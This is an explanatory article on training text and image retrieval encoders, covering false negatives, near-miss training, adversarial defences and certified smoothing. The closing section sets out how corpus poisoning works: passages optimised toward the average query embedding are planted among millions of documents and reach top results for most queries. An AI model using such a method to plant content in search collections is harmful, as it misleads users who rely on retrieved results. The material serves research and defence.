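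ViT is a transformer for images. All of Çağatan and colleagues' models in the table are ResNet50s. In Gupta and colleagues' AutoAttack results, every model fits the prediction. The models that spread photographs evenly lost more accuracy than the supervised model with the same architecture, and the other two lost less. DINO lost this advantage under three stronger attacks. With FGSM at 1/255, for example, its accuracy fell by 72%, compared with 46% for the supervised ViT.

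Çağatan and colleagues found the smallest loss in MoCoV3, which does use negatives. Part of the disagreement comes from architecture, because they found MoCoV3 less robust as a ViT than as a ResNet50, and Gupta and colleagues tested only the ViT. The attacks also differ, because Çağatan and colleagues include universal perturbations (single patterns added to every photograph), which the self-supervised models resisted relatively well. Successive versions of MoCo, all of which use negatives, lost 71%, 52% and 46%, and Çağatan and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to extra layers between the network and the loss function.

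*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* goes further against the proposed cause. In this 2022 study, contrastive models usually lost less accuracy than supervised ones on photographs with distorted brightness or shuffled patches. When the researchers added a term to supervised training that spreads out photographs within each class, the model became more robust to these distortions. The result concerns systematic distortions rather than attacks, so it doesn't directly contradict Gupta and colleagues, but it shows that a wider spread within classes isn't harmful in every respect.

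The CIFAR experiments are the strongest evidence, because Gupta and colleagues trained those models themselves under matching conditions and changed the false negatives directly. The results support a link between false negatives and fragility in small image models. The ImageNet comparisons don't establish that evenly spread embeddings are generally easier to attack. In some text retrieval comparisons, models with more evenly spread embeddings were actually more resistant to corpus poisoning.

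### Unlabelled answers in passage search

In passage search, false negatives come from missing labels. MS MARCO, a dataset of web search questions used to train many retrievers, has 8.8 million passages and an average of 1.1 labelled answers per question, because annotators judged only a few passages for each one. Treating unlabelled passages as non-matches is usually correct when they are picked at random. False negatives are more likely among hard negatives, which developers take from the top of a retriever's own results.

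In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) checked by hand the highest-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 MS MARCO questions. About 70% were correct answers or highly relevant. For a question about the test for a ruptured Achilles tendon, the labelled passage and the first unlabelled result both name the Thompson test, but the unlabelled one would have served as a hard negative.

The contrastive loss makes this worse, because it pushes hardest on the non-matches most similar to the query. Suppose that "Grapes can poison dogs" is unlabelled and has a similarity of 0.94 to the grape query. The labelled document A has a similarity of 0.96, and the carrot document B has 0.80. At τ = 0.1, the softmax gives A a probability of 0.50, the unlabelled answer 0.40 and B 0.10, so the loss pushes the unlabelled answer away four times as hard as B, even though the answer is correct.

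Qu and colleagues measured the harm on MS MARCO. They filtered candidate passages with a cross-encoder, a model that reads the question and passage together. It scored each passage from 0 to 1, and they kept only those below 0.1 as hard negatives.

| Non-matches used in training | MRR@10 |
|---|---|
| Answers to other questions | 0.333 |
| With unfiltered hard negatives added | 0.260 |
| With filtered hard negatives added | 0.364 |

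Training with unfiltered hard negatives made the retriever worse than training without any, while filtered ones made it better. Pushing similar passages apart therefore helped when they differed in relevance. The size of the gain is less certain because the test questions are labelled as sparsely as the training data, so a retriever gets no credit for ranking a good but unlabelled passage first.

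An alternative to filtering is SimANS, described in the survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), which picks negatives of moderate similarity because the most similar ones are the most likely to be unlabelled answers. This reduces the risk of training on false negatives, but it also excludes the hardest genuine non-matches. Another approach is to correct the labels. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to look for false negatives among the hard negatives of seven training datasets, then used the more expensive GPT-4o to recheck the ones it flagged.

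False negatives were also very common in MS MARCO. The paper reports in its text that up to 56% of training questions had at least one, but the counts in its table (326,301 of 485,823) come to 67%. In a dataset of scientific papers, the share was only about 3%.

They then compared three ways to use the corrections: discard every affected question, remove only the false negatives, or relabel them as additional matches. The scores are average nDCG@10 over 16 search tests from BEIR, a widely used collection.

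| Training data | E5 (base) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.508 | 0.504 |
| Affected questions discarded | 0.506 | not reported |
| False negatives removed | 0.511 | 0.502 |
| False negatives turned into matches | 0.515 | 0.518 |

The gains are small but extend to subjects that did not occur in training. On the seven BEIR tests of such subjects, the last method raised E5 from 0.425 to 0.445 and Qwen2.5-7B from 0.441 to 0.454. Removing the false negatives did not help Qwen2.5-7B, so its gain came from treating them as matches, which made training pull these passages towards the query instead of pushing them away.

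Experiments on image training support the opposite advice. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental False Negative Detection for Contrastive Learning*, grouped photographs by their embeddings during training and treated members of the same group as probable false negatives. Removing them from the non-matches worked better than turning them into matches, because the groups contained mistakes. Gupta and colleagues also avoided turning them into matches, since early mistakes hurt robustness. Turning false negatives into matches requires more reliable detection than removing them, because a wrong match pulls unrelated inputs together, whereas a wrong removal loses one non-match.

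GPT-4o is reliable enough to help, but it isn't very accurate. On 670 pairs of queries and hard negatives, its agreement with three human judges had a Cohen's kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.32. For a question about which of two magazines, *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur*, is about food, GPT-4o marked a passage about a third magazine, *Food & Wine*, as a correct answer. The original labels can be wrong too. For a question about the year the leading professional ice hockey league began, the passage labelled as correct gave 1997, while a supposed non-match gave the right year, 1917.

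*ARHN* (2026) continues the work on relabelling, using open-source language models. Much like the image research, it describes the damage from false negatives as training that pushes embeddings away from relevant content. But the search experiments above measure ranking quality, including on unfamiliar subjects, and involve no attacker. False negatives could plausibly make text retrievers easier to attack, as they seem to do for small image models, but these experiments don't test that.

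### Adding near-misses as negatives

The false negative problem comes from pushing apart texts that belong together, but near-misses raise the possibility that texts with different meanings need to be pushed further apart. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) tested the drawbacks of doing this in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*. They started from Kang and colleagues' theory that one vector can't capture both broad topics and fine distinctions.

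Ralev and colleagues fine-tuned four text encoders in two ways. The standard version used 100,000 examples from Natural Questions, each with a question, an answer and a non-matching passage. The other version mixed in 23,857 near-miss examples, 19.2% of the total. Each pairs a sentence with a version edited to add a negation, swap roles or attributes ("the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog"), or reverse a spatial relation. They then measured search performance on NanoBEIR, a reduced version of BEIR, without training on its subjects. Each score is the mean of three runs with different random seeds, followed by the spread between runs.

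| Encoder | nDCG@10, standard | nDCG@10, with near-misses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 ± 0.000 | 0.401 ± 0.001 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 ± 0.001 | 0.424 ± 0.005 | −9.2% |
| GTE-Small | 0.481 ± 0.002 | 0.442 ± 0.006 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 ± 0.001 | 0.324 ± 0.018 | −40.3% |

The share of queries with a relevant document ranked first fell by 12 to 13% for the first three encoders and by 44% for the fourth.

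After standard training, sentences with reversed spatial relations had almost the same embeddings as the originals, and the other near-misses were about as similar to their originals as real answers are to their questions. Training on near-misses clearly lowered the similarity for negations and spatial reversals. It also lowered the average for swapped roles and attributes, but their scores still overlapped with those of the other categories. The encoders therefore lost search quality without gaining a reliable way to recognize a changed meaning.

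### Other explanations for the drop

Ralev and colleagues trained every version of an encoder for the same time, typically about four minutes, and adjusted the number of steps to fit, so the version with near-misses saw about a fifth fewer ordinary search examples. That alone seems unlikely to explain the 8 to 9% drop, since the encoders could already represent text before this training, but no control run replaced the near-misses with something harmless. The drop might also shrink with more training steps. Ralev and colleagues don't give the encoders' scores before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether near-misses damaged existing ability or only prevented an improvement.

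The data mixture is a more serious alternative. Each near-miss example uses the sentence itself as its own match. That pair already has a similarity of about 1, so the model learns almost nothing from the example about which rewordings belong together, and nearly all of the example's effect is to push the near-miss away. The push is also strong. At the training temperature, τ = 0.1, and counting only the near-miss as a negative, the near-miss's share of the softmax total falls to 1% only when its similarity falls to about 0.54. A sentence and its denial would then be much less similar than the grape query and the document about carrots, which had a similarity of 0.80.

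An ordinary search test may count both a sentence and its denial as relevant, because both address the topic. For such a test, some of the near-misses used in training act as false negatives, so we would expect the score to drop. Training with genuine paraphrases as the matches, or with a weaker push, would show whether the drop comes from sensitivity to meaning or from this method of teaching it. In the study by van den Elsen and colleagues, stopping training earlier avoided much of the damage to ordinary search, which suggests that the training method matters.

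The 40% figure comes from GTE-ModernBERT-base, whose scores varied far more between runs after near-miss training (0.018) than before (0.001). The model's size may have made it more sensitive to the learning rate or left it with fewer training steps in the fixed time. If the loss came from a limit on what one vector can hold, it should be smaller for this model, whose embeddings have 768 numbers while those of the other three have 384. The 40% figure is therefore poor evidence for a geometric limit and may mostly reflect a failed training run.

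The effect remains without that model. The other three lost 0.038 to 0.043, at least six times the spread between their runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, they share the same data, loss and near-miss examples, so they are not three independent tests. The experiment shows that this way of adding near-misses reliably harms search on unfamiliar subjects, but other ways might not. The theory behind the experiment also depends on an extra assumption, as Lo's construction showed.

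### Checkers that compare texts token by token

Ralev and colleagues propose leaving fine distinctions to a second stage. The encoder finds 100 candidates by ordinary cosine similarity, and a small checker then scores each one using the separate vectors for its tokens. For query tokens *q*<sub>i</sub> and candidate tokens *c*<sub>j</sub>, the checker starts from a grid of similarities:

$$M_{ij}=\cos(q_i,c_j)$$

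For "dog bit man" and "man bit dog", the grid would look like this if each word had a vector independent of its neighbours and unrelated to the others:

| | man | bit | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **bit** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **man** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest checker averages the whole grid. Another, MaxSim, averages the highest value in each row. Here it gives (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1, the same score as for an identical sentence, because it ignores where the matching words appear in the candidate. An identical sentence would put the ones along the other diagonal, but a checker can detect this difference only if it uses positions. Ralev and colleagues therefore also tried a version of MaxSim that favours words in similar positions, as well as a small convolutional network and a small transformer, which both learn patterns in the grid. Real token vectors depend on their context,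 so the contrast is less extreme in practice.

They tested the checkers on reordering the NanoBEIR candidates and on scoring 5,964 near-miss pairs held back from training. In one setting they trained only the checker, and in the other they trained the checker and the encoder together.

With a fixed encoder, MaxSim was the best and most consistent at reordering search results, but it gave near-miss pairs nearly the same scores as identical sentences. The two learned networks gave near-misses much lower scores but were not always among the best at reordering. When Ralev and colleagues trained the encoder and checker together, the small transformer produced the largest and most reliable gains in search and was the best at detecting reversed spatial relations.

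MaxSim's results show that a good score on an ordinary search benchmark is little evidence that a model handles near-misses well. NevIR's results also suggest this, because ColBERTv1, which also compares texts token by token, did worse there than random guessing.

The small transformer's scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The near-miss test contains only pairs that differ in meaning and rewards low scores, so a checker that gave every pair a low score would pass. A convincing test would also include paraphrases that the checker has to accept. The held-back pairs also come from the same three types of edit as the training pairs. Van den Elsen and colleagues found that learning on negation was dataset-specific, which is a reason to expect weaker results on other types of edit.

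## Training experiments that make retrieval models resistant to attack

Training on near-misses makes an encoder react more strongly to certain edits. Adversarial training makes a model react less to the edits an attacker might use. With θ for the model's parameters and *L* for its loss, it solves

$$\min_\theta\ \operatorname*{avg}_{x}\ \max_{x'\in P(x)} L(\theta, x')$$

*P*(*x*) is the set of permitted versions of the input *x*. At each training step, a program searches *P*(*x*) for the version with the highest loss, and training then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on that version. For images, the program can follow the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the loss. For text, it tries replacement words.

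Training teaches the model to treat everything in *P*(*x*) as equivalent to *x*, so the definition of the set determines which differences the model is trained to ignore. If some of the permitted changes alter the meaning, the model becomes excessively invariant, like the over-robust digit classifiers.

### Two kinds of ranking error

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied adversarial training to re-rankers in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*. Their attacker takes a document already in the collection and tries to raise its rank for a given query by replacing up to a fixed share of its words with synonyms.

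They split the model's errors under attack into two parts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had introduced this split for image classifiers in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), the paper behind a training method known as TRADES. In the ranking version, the natural error is the share of documents that the model puts in the wrong position when nobody is attacking. The boundary error is the share that it puts in the right position but that a permitted change could lift higher. Their sum is the robust error:

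$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

Suppose a model ranks ten documents and puts two in the wrong position, and an attacker could move three of the other eight up the ranking by swapping synonyms. The natural error is 0.2, the boundary error is 0.3, and the robust error is their sum, 0.5.

The right positions of most documents are unknown, so training cannot measure the boundary error directly. Liu and colleagues therefore use an upper bound that needs only the model's own ranking. With π(*d*) for the position that the model gives document *d*,

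$$R_{\text{bdy}} \le \operatorname*{avg}_{d}\ \max_{d'\in P(d)} \mathbf{1}\big[\pi(d')\ne\pi(d)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the share of documents that some permitted change can move to a different position. Every document that counts towards the boundary error also counts here, because an attacker who raises it in the ranking changes its position. The published proof is longer and uses an equality that fails for a document already ranked one place too high, but the theorem holds without that step. They call the property of keeping every position fixed "perturbation invariance".

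If one of the two misplaced documents in the example can also rise, the bound is 0.4, while the true boundary error is 0.3. For upward moves, the bound exceeds the boundary error by at most the natural error. The paper presents this as evidence that the bound is tight, but the natural error counts every document that is not in its exact place. In a list of 100 candidates, that is probably most of them, so the bound could be quite loose.

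### From the bound to a training loss

Liu and colleagues describe the bound as differentiable, meaning that training can follow its gradient. As written, it counts position changes, and a count jumps whenever two documents swap places. They therefore replace it with a smooth measure of how much an attack disturbs the ranking. The full loss is

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{nat}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{adv}}$$

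*L*<sub>nat</sub> is the contrastive loss on labelled documents, and *L*<sub>adv</sub> measures the disturbance. A larger λ puts more weight on clean performance. *L*<sub>adv</sub> can use unlabelled documents.

They tried three measures of disturbance. The KL version turns the scores of all candidates into shares that add up to one and compares the shares before and after the attack. The ListNet version compares the probabilities of whole orderings. The ListMLE version asks how probable the original order is under the attacked scores. For three documents whose original order is A, B, C, with attacked scores *a*, *b* and *c*, it is

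$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\log\left(\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}+e^{c}}\cdot\frac{e^{b}}{e^{b}+e^{c}}\right)$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.72. If an attack raises C's score to 1.5, the loss rises to 1.65.

A model that gives every document the same score, like the constant encoder, has a KL loss of zero because an attack cannot change its scores. With the KL loss, only *L*<sub>nat</sub> penalizes such a model. Its ListMLE loss is log 6 = 1.79, higher than in either case above, so the ListMLE version also trains the model to tell documents apart.

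### Clean and attacked scores on web search

Liu and colleagues tested the method on MS MARCO. BM25 found 100 candidate passages per query, and the model under test re-ranked them. For each of 1,000 queries, they attacked nine passages from positions 11 to 100. For training, they attacked ten passages for each of 100,000 queries, replacing at most 20 words per passage. None of these training passages was a labelled answer. They set λ to 0.5.

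The table shows results for a BERT-based re-ranker. Here the attack success rate is the share of attacked passages that rise by at least one place, which is much easier than reaching the top results.

| Training | MRR@10, no attack | MRR@10, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92.1% |
| Extra copies with random synonyms | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63.2% |
| CertDR | 0.320 | 0.303 | 56.9% |
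| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55.1% |
| Invariance loss, KL | 0.386 | 0.369 | 41.2% |
| Invariance loss, ListNet | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36.1% |
| Invariance loss, ListMLE | 0.391 | 0.371 | 38.3% |

CertDR is an earlier defence with a mathematical guarantee, which it obtains by smoothing the model over random changes. Its clean score is 16% below that of standard training. Even under attack, the undefended model ranked better than CertDR did. (The success rate for CertDR uses a different definition, so it is not comparable with the others.)

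Random synonyms and ordinary adversarial training raised the score under attack but lowered it without an attack, which is the familiar trade-off. The invariance loss improved both scores. The same pattern held for two other re-rankers, one weaker than BERT and one stronger.

The gain on clean data is small, and with BERT, only the ListMLE version was significantly better than the best other method on clean MRR@10. The gain may come from the additional unlabelled passages rather than from robustness, and the experiment has no control that trains on those passages without attacking them. The results still show that defending against this attack need not lower clean performance.

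Even with the defence, more than a third of the attacked passages still rose in the ranking, and the test used the same kind of attack as the training. Passages rewritten to fool BERT also lowered BM25's MRR@10 from 0.187 to 0.162, although BM25 only matches words.

The attack program chose the synonyms, and the paper does not report that people checked whether the rewritten passages kept their meaning. Whether two words are synonyms depends on context. "Pale" can replace "light" in a passage about paint but not in one about a light meal. If the program makes such mistakes, the invariance loss trains the model to ignore real differences in meaning.

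It is also unclear whether the result carries over to encoders, which, unlike re-rankers, cannot learn to ignore a wording for one query alone.

### Image search with two definitions of a match

In *ARIA*, Li, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) trained encoders directly for image attribution, which matches a picture found online to a trusted database of originals to show people where it came from. The picture may have been resized or compressed, and it may also have been edited to mislead.

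Two earlier systems treat edited pictures differently. One matches them to their originals and uses a separate model to highlight what has changed. The other, OSCAR-Net, is designed to keep manipulated pictures from matching their originals, so that they don't receive the originals' credentials. Li and colleagues trained both kinds of system to resist attack, a rare test of how the definition of a match affects the trade-offs of robustness.

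Their attacker knows the encoder's parameters and may change every pixel by up to 8/255. They chose this limit, the most common in the literature, as a proxy for changes that people cannot see, though Bartoldson and colleagues found that changes of this size can alter what people recognize in very small photographs. That is less likely at higher resolution. The researchers also chose which distortions to treat as harmless, including cropping, rotation and JPEG compression. The edited pictures come from PSBattles, which pairs originals with manipulated versions.

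Training uses a contrastive loss that treats altered copies of a picture as matches. Before each model update, up to three gradient steps change the pixels of every picture in the batch to maximize the loss. This roughly doubles the training time. With a single gradient step, performance became unstable.

The next table shows how often the system that matches edited pictures to their originals ranked the right original first among more than two million pictures.

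| Training on one million pictures | Distorted copies, no attack | Distorted copies, attack | Edited pictures, no attack | Edited pictures, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.8% | 1.3% | 88.6% | 0.4% |
| Changes up to 2/255 | 97.3% | 79.0% | 90.8% | 81.0% |
| Changes up to 4/255 | 96.4% | 83.0% | 91.6% | 85.1% |
| Changes up to 8/255 | 94.2% | 83.7% | 90.4% | 85.5% |

The abstract compares 91.6% and 85.1% with 80.1% and 0.0% from the earlier system. That system was trained on a different collection, so the first row of the table is a fairer baseline. Compared with that row, training at 4/255 lowered recall by 1.4 points on distorted copies and raised it by 3 points on edited pictures. Under attack, it raised recall by more than 80 points on both. Nearly all the sensitivity that this attack exploited was therefore unnecessary for the task.

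A small visual test is consistent with these results. Li and colleagues started from a plain grey image and changed it until the encoder gave it the same binary code as a chosen photograph. The resulting image was an obscure fine-grained pattern when the encoder had ordinary training, but it roughly showed the shapes in the photograph when the encoder had adversarial training. They show only two photographs, but the result suggests that adversarial training made the encoder rely more on features that people can see.

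The protection weakens quickly beyond the limit used in training. In a smaller test with 500 other pictures, the model trained at 8/255 found the right original for 60.0% of pictures when the attacker could change pixels by up to 16/255, and for 15.4% when the limit was 32/255.

The results for OSCAR-Net are much less favourable. The columns show how often a search with a distorted copy returned its original, and a score that is higher when edited pictures stay apart from their originals.

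| Training | Distorted copies find their original | Edited pictures stay apart, no attack | Edited pictures stay apart, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.4% | 81.1% | 22.9% |
| Changes up to 2/255 | 39.6% | 85.0% | 42.8% |
| Changes up to 4/255 | 43.4% | 85.8% | 45.2% |
| Changes up to 8/255 | 38.1% | 85.9% | 66.3% |

The attack in the last column makes an edited picture look like its original to the encoder, so a resistant encoder has to tell the two apart. The defended models did this better but became much worse at recognizing genuine copies. The paper's conclusion calls the loss of accuracy in its trade-offs "minor", which does not fit a fall from 66.4% to 38.1%.

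The permitted pixel changes were the same size in both systems, but performance fell far more in the system that had to treat small edits as differences. This is consistent with a trade-off between separating near-misses and tolerating distortions. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of how each system defines a match, because OSCAR-Net also has a different design, including an object detector, and its test used a smaller set of other pictures.

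### When the pressure is too strong

Liu and colleagues varied λ from 0.2 to 0.8. Very large values made the BERT re-ranker much less robust with little gain on clean data, while very small values noticeably reduced clean performance and barely improved robustness.

Strong pressure towards robustness in training is dangerous because it can favour the constant encoder, which gives every input the same embedding. For the grape query, with document A as the match, document B as the only non-match and τ = 0.1, the contrastive loss is 0.18. If an attacker rewords the query so that its embedding turns 15 degrees towards B, the similarity to A falls to 0.85, the similarity to B rises to 0.93, and the loss rises to 1.12. The constant encoder has a loss of log 2 = 0.69 whatever the attacker does, so training that counts only the worst case would favour it.

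Training does not require a choice between these two, because it averages over many queries and may find an encoder that keeps A ahead of B under attack. But fewer encoders can do this against a stronger attacker, and they may be harder to reach from where training starts.

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, documented a milder version of the problem in CLIP image encoders. They studied FARE, an earlier method that retrains an encoder without labels. With *E*<sub>0</sub> for the original encoder and *E* for the new one, FARE minimizes

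$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert E(x+\delta)-E_0(x)\rVert^2$$

where δ changes each pixel by at most a fixed amount. The new encoder should place an attacked picture where the old one placed the clean picture. The original encoder therefore decides where each picture belongs, and the pixel limit decides which changes leave it there. When Khodabandeh and colleagues raised the limit to 8/255 or 10/255, accuracy on clean pictures dropped sharply early in training.

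A constant encoder can also have a low loss here. If it always returns the average of the original embeddings, its loss is their average squared distance from that point, and no attack can increase it. An encoder has a higher loss than this if its attacked embeddings have a larger average squared distance from the originals, however good its clean results are.

### Limiting how far clean embeddings may drift

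LORE adds a constraint to FARE's loss. The new embedding of every clean picture must stay near the old one:

$$\lVert E(x)-E_0(x)\rVert^2 \le \rho\,\lVert E_0(x)\rVert^2$$

A small network gives each picture its own penalty weight, which increases when the picture breaks the constraint. Training alternates between updating the encoder and updating these weights. A single weight shared by all pictures controls only the average drift, and it worked less well.

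With ρ = 0.1, the most common setting in the experiments, the constraint rules out a constant encoder if any two pictures in the collection have original embeddings with a cosine below 0.8. A constant encoder maps every picture to the same point, and the constraint requires that point to lie within √0.1 of every original embedding. No two original embeddings can then be more than 0.63 apart, which for embeddings of length one means a cosine of at least 0.8.

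The constraint does not preserve rankings as tightly. Khodabandeh and colleagues prove that it limits the change in any cosine similarity to 2√ρ, or 0.63 at ρ = 0.1. The exact limit is about 0.32, because an embedding that stays within the constraint can turn by at most 18 degrees. The margin in the grape example was only 0.16, so a drift that leaves most classification answers intact could still reorder close results in a large collection. At ρ = 0.01, the exact limit is about 0.10.

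They tested the encoders on image classification with CLIP, which compares a picture's embedding with those of the class names and picks the closest. This amounts to searching a very small collection. The table shows average accuracy on 13 datasets not used in training.

| Encoder | Limit in training | No attack | Attack up to 1/255 | Attack up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 64.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
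| FARE | 1/255 | 60.0% | 35.6% | 1.8% |
| LORE | 1/255 | 60.5% | 38.7% | 3.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 54.1% | 39.4% | 9.4% |
| LORE | 2/255 | 57.0% | 42.5% | 10.8% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 44.7% | 37.2% | 18.2% |
| LORE | 4/255 | 50.2% | 42.2% | 22.5% |

LORE did better than FARE in every column at each training limit. With FARE, raising the limit from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered accuracy even under the weakest attack, because a model that gets the clean picture wrong also gets the attacked one wrong.

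In theory, adding a constraint cannot lower the minimum loss under attack, because the unconstrained problem already includes every encoder that satisfies the constraint. LORE's better accuracy under attack therefore suggests that FARE's training stopped at a poor solution. Part of FARE's drop in clean accuracy came from the training method and was avoidable.

LORE's clean accuracy still fell substantially, from 64.0% to 50.2%, at the strongest training limit in the table, where its accuracy under the corresponding attack was 22.5%. These results show that a better method can reduce the trade-off, but not whether it can remove it.

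The outcome also depends on the encoder. The small version of DINOv2, a family of image encoders trained without text, had a clean accuracy of 55.1% when trained at 8/255 with FARE and 75.1% with LORE. Under an attack of the same size, its accuracy was 8.1% with FARE and 13.7% with LORE.

### Leaving the encoder unchanged

*Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining the encoder. It studies models that put images, video, sound and other inputs into one space, such as ImageBind and UniBind. Changes of up to 2/255 reduced UniBind's accuracy by about 95% on images and by 100% on 3D point clouds.

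Liao and colleagues add a small network, or head, after each encoder. The head first learns to reproduce the encoder's clean output, then trains on adversarial examples. They report that accuracy under attack rose by up to 47.3 percentage points at 4/255, while classification and retrieval on clean inputs were as good as before or better. The heads contain less than 1% of the parameters.

The head receives only the embedding, so if an attack gave a picture of a dog exactly the same embedding as a clean picture of a cat, the head would have to treat them alike. A large gain from a head alone therefore implies that many attacked embeddings still contain enough information to recover the right answer. Some of the damage would then come from how the system reads the embedding, as the corrected scores for negated queries also suggested.

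The same numerical limit applies to all kinds of input, although it became a convention for photographs. A change that people cannot see in a photograph may have no natural equivalent in a sound recording or a 3D scan. Text is harder still, because people can see even its smallest changes.

### A guarantee from averaging

Adversarial training protects against the attacks that the search program finds, but a stronger program may find others. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, instead built an image search with a mathematical guarantee. They take an ordinary encoder *E*, add random noise to the picture many times, and average the resulting embeddings:

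$$G(x) = \operatorname*{avg}_{z} E(x+z)$$

Each number in *z* comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. This method is called randomized smoothing. Moving the picture slightly hardly changes the set of noisy versions, so the average cannot move much either, however erratic *E* is. If every embedding from *E* has length one, then

$$\lVert G(x)-G(y)\rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert}{\sigma}$$

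The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 0.8/σ. It is 8 at σ = 0.1 and 0.8 at σ = 1.

The guarantee concerns the first result, which should belong to the same class as the query, such as another photograph of the same product. Let *g* be the query's distance to the nearest picture of another class minus its distance to the nearest picture of its own class. The first result keeps the right class as long as the query's embedding moves by less than *g*/2, which gives the familiar radius of margin divided by Lipschitz constant. With a slightly sharper bound on the movement, Wu and colleagues obtain

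$$r = 2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac12+\frac{g}{8}\right)$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. For σ = 1 and *g* = 0.4, the radius is about 0.25. No change to the query with a straight-line length below 0.25 can then bring up a first result of the wrong class.

The averaging that provides the guarantee also tends to shrink the gap *g*, because embeddings that point in different directions partly cancel out and *G* places pictures closer together than *E* does. As σ grows, the bound on the distance between any two pictures approaches zero, and *G* approaches the constant encoder.

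Wu and colleagues tested noise levels (σ) from 0.1 to 1 on photographs of products, birds and cars. Adding more noise let the search certify its results against larger changes, but it lowered Recall@1, even for unaltered queries. Training the original encoder on noisy pictures helped in every setting on the product photographs, because an ordinary encoder is not trained on such noise. Larger embeddings also gave more robust results.

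The permitted set is every change shorter than *r*, and no person had to judge whether these changes preserve the meaning. That hardly matters because the changes are so small. The gap *g* cannot exceed 2, so the radius cannot exceed 1.35σ. The pictures have 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so at σ = 1 even the largest possible radius is too small to cover a change of 1/255 to every value. Covering ARIA's limit of 8/255 per value would take a radius of about 12.

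Computing the average is also slow, because the system uses 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. This takes about three minutes per picture on an Nvidia Tesla P40 processor, so one processor would need nearly six years for a million pictures. With 10,000 copies, the system rejected 14% of the queries it would otherwise have answered correctly, because the estimate was too uncertain to certify them. With 100,000 copies, it still rejected about 4%. The guarantee for each query holds with 99% probability.

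The guarantee covers changes to the query while the collection stays the same. An attacker can reduce the gap *g* directly by adding a picture of the wrong class to the collection that is closer to the query than any picture of the right class.

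## Attack experiments on working retrieval systems

Researchers have tested corpus poisoning by planting passages and images in search systems built on widely used encoders and counting how often ordinary queries returned them. The way these attacks succeed can help show whether they exploit the sensitivity that search needs.

### One position near many queries

The attacker wants one item to score well for many queries. Let *q*<sub>1</sub>, …, *q*<sub>n</sub> be the queries' embeddings, each of length one, and let *p* be the embedding of the planted item. Then

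$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\cdot p = c\cdot p, \qquad c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i$$

The item's average similarity to the queries is therefore its dot product with their average, *c*. If *p* also has length one, this similarity is highest when *p* points in the same direction as *c*, and it then equals the length of *c*.

Three queries about unrelated subjects might have the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their average, scaled to length one, is (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), which has a cosine of 0.58 with each query. A planted document with this embedding ranks first for all three queries if the correct documents have a cosine of 0.5 with their queries, but for none of them if the correct documents have a cosine of 0.9.

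With more queries, the result depends on how similar they are to one another. If ρ is the average cosine between two different queries, then

$$\lVert c\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho$$

For a hundred perpendicular queries, the length of *c* is only 0.1, so no single position is close to all of them. For thousands of queries with ρ = 0.2, the length is about √0.2 ≈ 0.45, so the centre is more than twice as similar to a typical query as two queries are to each other. This attack therefore depends on queries sharing a common direction and on the attacker finding an input that the encoder places there.

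### Planted passages in collections of millions

*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* tested this on text. A program started from ordinary passages and replaced tokens in each one so that its embedding moved towards the average embedding of a group of training queries. The researchers added the results to the roughly 2.7 million Wikipedia passages of Natural Questions and ran 3,452 queries that the program had not used. The table shows the share of these queries for which a planted passage reached the top 20. The last column comes from *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025), which repeated the attack.

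| Encoder | 1 planted | 10 planted | 50 planted | 50 planted, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, trained without labelled pairs | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever, then trained on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| DPR | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 7.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% | 34.5% |

With 500 passages planted, under 0.02% of the collection, the attack got a planted passage into the top 20 for at least half the queries on every encoder. Li and colleagues repeated the experiments and broadly confirmed the results, except that a single passage against the second Contriever succeeded for 48.4% of queries, compared with 0.5% in the original. They suspect the original figure is a misprint.

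The passages also worked on subjects they were not built for. The researchers added 50 passages, made from Natural Questions for the first Contriever, to other collections. The passages reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance, 97.2% of questions from the forum Quora and 69.6% of queries in ArguAna, a collection of arguments. Some of these collections are small (ArguAna has about 8,700 documents), so 50 passages make up a larger share of them.

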